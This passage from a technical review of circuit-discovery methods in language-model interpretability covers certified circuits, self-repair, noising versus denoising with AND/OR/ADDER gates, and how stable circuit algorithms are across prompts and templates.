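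*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this averaging implicitly assumes every prompt is an instance of one computation. The standard procedure returns a single circuit even when there are two. If half the prompts use one circuit and half use another, averaging may produce a mixture that the model never uses as a whole. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the circuits for individual prompts before averaging them, but they then have to decide how different two circuits must be to count as separate. This is the same partitioning problem, applied to prompts instead of components.

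Wu and colleagues also tested whether sparse training would make a model use the same circuit for every template. In Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did circuits for different tasks. The sparse models may simply have fewer parts to share among their computations.

### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee that a circuit will survive small changes to the dataset. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

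1. Make 1,000 smaller versions of the dataset, deleting each example with probability *p*.
2. Run the discovery method on every version, and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
3. Certify a component as inside the circuit if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the results, or as outside if it is missing from more than τ. Otherwise, abstain.

The final circuit contains only the components certified as inside it. A statistical test accounts for the limited number of versions, so the certificates hold with 99.9% confidence.

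The guarantee covers any combination of up to *r* insertions, deletions and substitutions of examples. These changes can affect a vote only in versions that keep at least one of the affected examples. The probability that a version keeps none of them is *p*ʳ, so the changes can reduce a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. A component that starts above τ therefore keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − *p*ʳ) is at least 0.5. Solving for *r* gives

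r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ at 0.95 and *p* at 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. A component with 96% of the votes will have at least 56% after any one change, which is still a majority but well below the 95% needed for a certificate. The theorem in *Certified Circuits* states that the certified decision stays the same, but the proof establishes only that the majority does. In the worst case, if one example were changed and the procedure repeated, it could abstain on a component it had certified before.

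To get a wider guarantee, researchers have to delete more of the data or demand a larger majority, and both have drawbacks. In tests on an image classifier with 50 images per class, the procedure abstained on as many as 50% to 75% of the components when the guarantee covered more than about three changes, and the circuits' accuracy fell sharply. With 500 images per class, abstentions stayed below 30% for guarantees of up to 11 changes. Computing time is less of an obstacle. Anani and colleagues stored each image's scores and reused them, so the procedure took about 2.4 times as long as finding one ordinary circuit.

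The language-task experiments in GPT-2 small used 100 prompts and much higher deletion rates. On the year-range task, a deletion probability of 0.99 gave a guarantee against 50 changes, or half the dataset. At that rate, versions of the dataset contain one prompt on average, and more than a third contain none. The certified circuit is stable, but it is based on votes from tiny samples and may differ considerably from the circuit that the full dataset would give.

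The certified circuits were often smaller than ordinary ones. On the indirect-object task, circuits from EAP-IG needed 30% of the model's edges to reach 100% accuracy, and certified circuits needed 13%. On the year-range task, the figures were 4% and 1%.

The results for images look even better but are harder to interpret. Certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the components, while ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70%. But the researchers tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. On one set of especially hard images, certified circuits scored 94% and the full model scored 7%, so these circuits are not faithful to the model, even if they are stable.

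A certificate does not show that a circuit is unique or complete. Another discovery method could produce a different circuit with its own certificate. And if a discovery method misses the same backup head in every version of the dataset, the procedure will certify that the head is outside the circuit.

### Self-repair

The backup name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit are an example of self-repair, where other components compensate for an ablated one. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda, who found that later components can make up part of the loss, and that how much they make up varies between inputs.

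Suppose a head adds 1 to the score of the right answer on each of two prompts. When a researcher ablates it, later heads restore 0.7 of the loss on the first prompt and 0.1 on the second, so the measured effects are 0.3 and 0.9 even though the head contributed equally to both. With a threshold of 0.5, the circuit includes the head only on the second prompt. This kind of self-repair can therefore make an estimated circuit look unstable, in addition to hiding components that contribute. It may account for some of the variation between prompts that Méloux and colleagues measured.

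One remedy is to hold the later components at their original values while ablating the head, as Wang and colleagues did when they tested direct routes between heads. The measured effect is then 1 on both prompts, which is what the head normally contributes. The other figures are needed to predict what happens when the head is removed, because the later components can then change in response.

If two parts each supply enough of the same signal all the time, ablating either one has no effect, even when everything else is held fixed so that later components can't respond. To see the effect, researchers have to remove both, or start with neither and add them back one at a time.

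### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method based on adding parts back. It distinguishes two directions of intervention, noising and denoising. Most circuit searches use noising, which is ordinary ablation with values from a counterfactual prompt. In denoising, researchers run the model on the counterfactual prompt and restore one component's original value.

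Which components each direction finds depends on how the components combine. Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. The table shows what happens to a two-input gate whose output is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one.

| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
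| AND | Output falls from 1 to 0, so both inputs are found | Output stays at 0, so neither input is found |
| OR | Output stays at 1, so neither input is found | Output rises from 0 to 1, so both inputs are found |
| ADDER | Output falls from 1 to 0.5, so both inputs are found | Output rises from 0 to 0.5, so both inputs are found |

The AND gate is the torch with its bulb and battery, and the OR gate is a pair of redundant bulbs. The table applies when the researcher tests each input separately, as gradient-based methods such as EAP in effect do. ACDC removes edges one after another, so it will find only one input of an OR gate, as it did with heads D and E. The resulting circuit can be faithful but is incomplete.

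Chen and colleagues therefore search with both noising and denoising. They label an edge as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising does, and an ADDER gate if both do. This requires far less computation than testing every combination of edges. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different, necessary functions.

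The labels are reliable only if the two searches use comparable thresholds. If the denoising threshold is too strict, that search will miss some ADDER inputs, and the method will incorrectly label them as AND inputs.

Gates that feed into other gates cause a more basic problem. Suppose a room is lit by a lamp and by a torch that needs both its bulb and its battery, and we record only whether there is any light. If we remove one item at a time, the room stays lit, so we find nothing. If we start in the dark and add one item at a time, we find the lamp but still miss the bulb and the battery. Chen and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that each gate connects directly to the output, but a language model has many layers in which such combinations could arise. Researchers who suspect such a combination could remove the components they have already found and search again. With the lamp gone,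 removing either the bulb or the battery would darken the room, so the second search would find both.

### What can survive a change of components

A circuit's algorithm may be more stable than its components. Hu and colleagues cite studies from 2024, including one by Tigges and colleagues, in which the circuits' algorithms stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the particular components changed. For example, a model might keep discarding the repeated name in a sentence and choosing the other one, even if different attention heads performed these steps as training continued.

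This could also explain some of the differences between templates. Wu and colleagues infer from the lack of overlap that models use redundant algorithms for the same task, but two circuits with no edges in common can still carry out the same steps. To tell whether they do, researchers would need to intervene on one step, such as detecting the repeated name, and check whether the effect is the same for every template.

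This kind of stability is better evidence for what the model computes than for where its boundaries lie. A claim about what the model computes also needs its own evidence. In the XOR network, two algorithms passed a strict test of their intermediate steps, so neither the algorithm nor the circuit was unique.

Méloux and colleagues themselves offer another defence, that if an explanation only has to help people predict or control a model, it may not matter that other explanations would do so equally well. This is close to the standard that Williams and colleagues recommend for judging decompositions, and an incomplete circuit can meet it. Wang and colleagues correctly inferred from their circuit that repeating the right name would mislead GPT-2 small, although the circuit had failed their hardest test of completeness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cites a 2025 study by Sun, who found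 that how consistently a model uses the same circuitry across variants of an input predicts how well it generalises, for instance to longer inputs.

Using circuits to control models has proved less reliable. Wu and colleagues cite studies that improved a model's performance on a task by adjusting its circuit. But when they took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence and used it to change the model's computation on another, the model favoured singular verbs. An intervention that works on the prompts researchers have tested may therefore have the opposite effect on a new one.

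Interventions on a circuit can also affect other behaviours. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are consistent across prompts for a task but overlap heavily with the circuits for other tasks. Removing one harms the other tasks as much as its own. Removing a circuit made of neurons harms its own task far more than any other, but few of the neurons recur from prompt to prompt. Researchers can't precisely switch off one behaviour with either kind of circuit.

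How complete a circuit has to be depends on its use. A partial circuit is enough to start looking for inputs that might mislead a model, because researchers can test each prediction directly. Removing a behaviour also requires finding the backup components that would take over.
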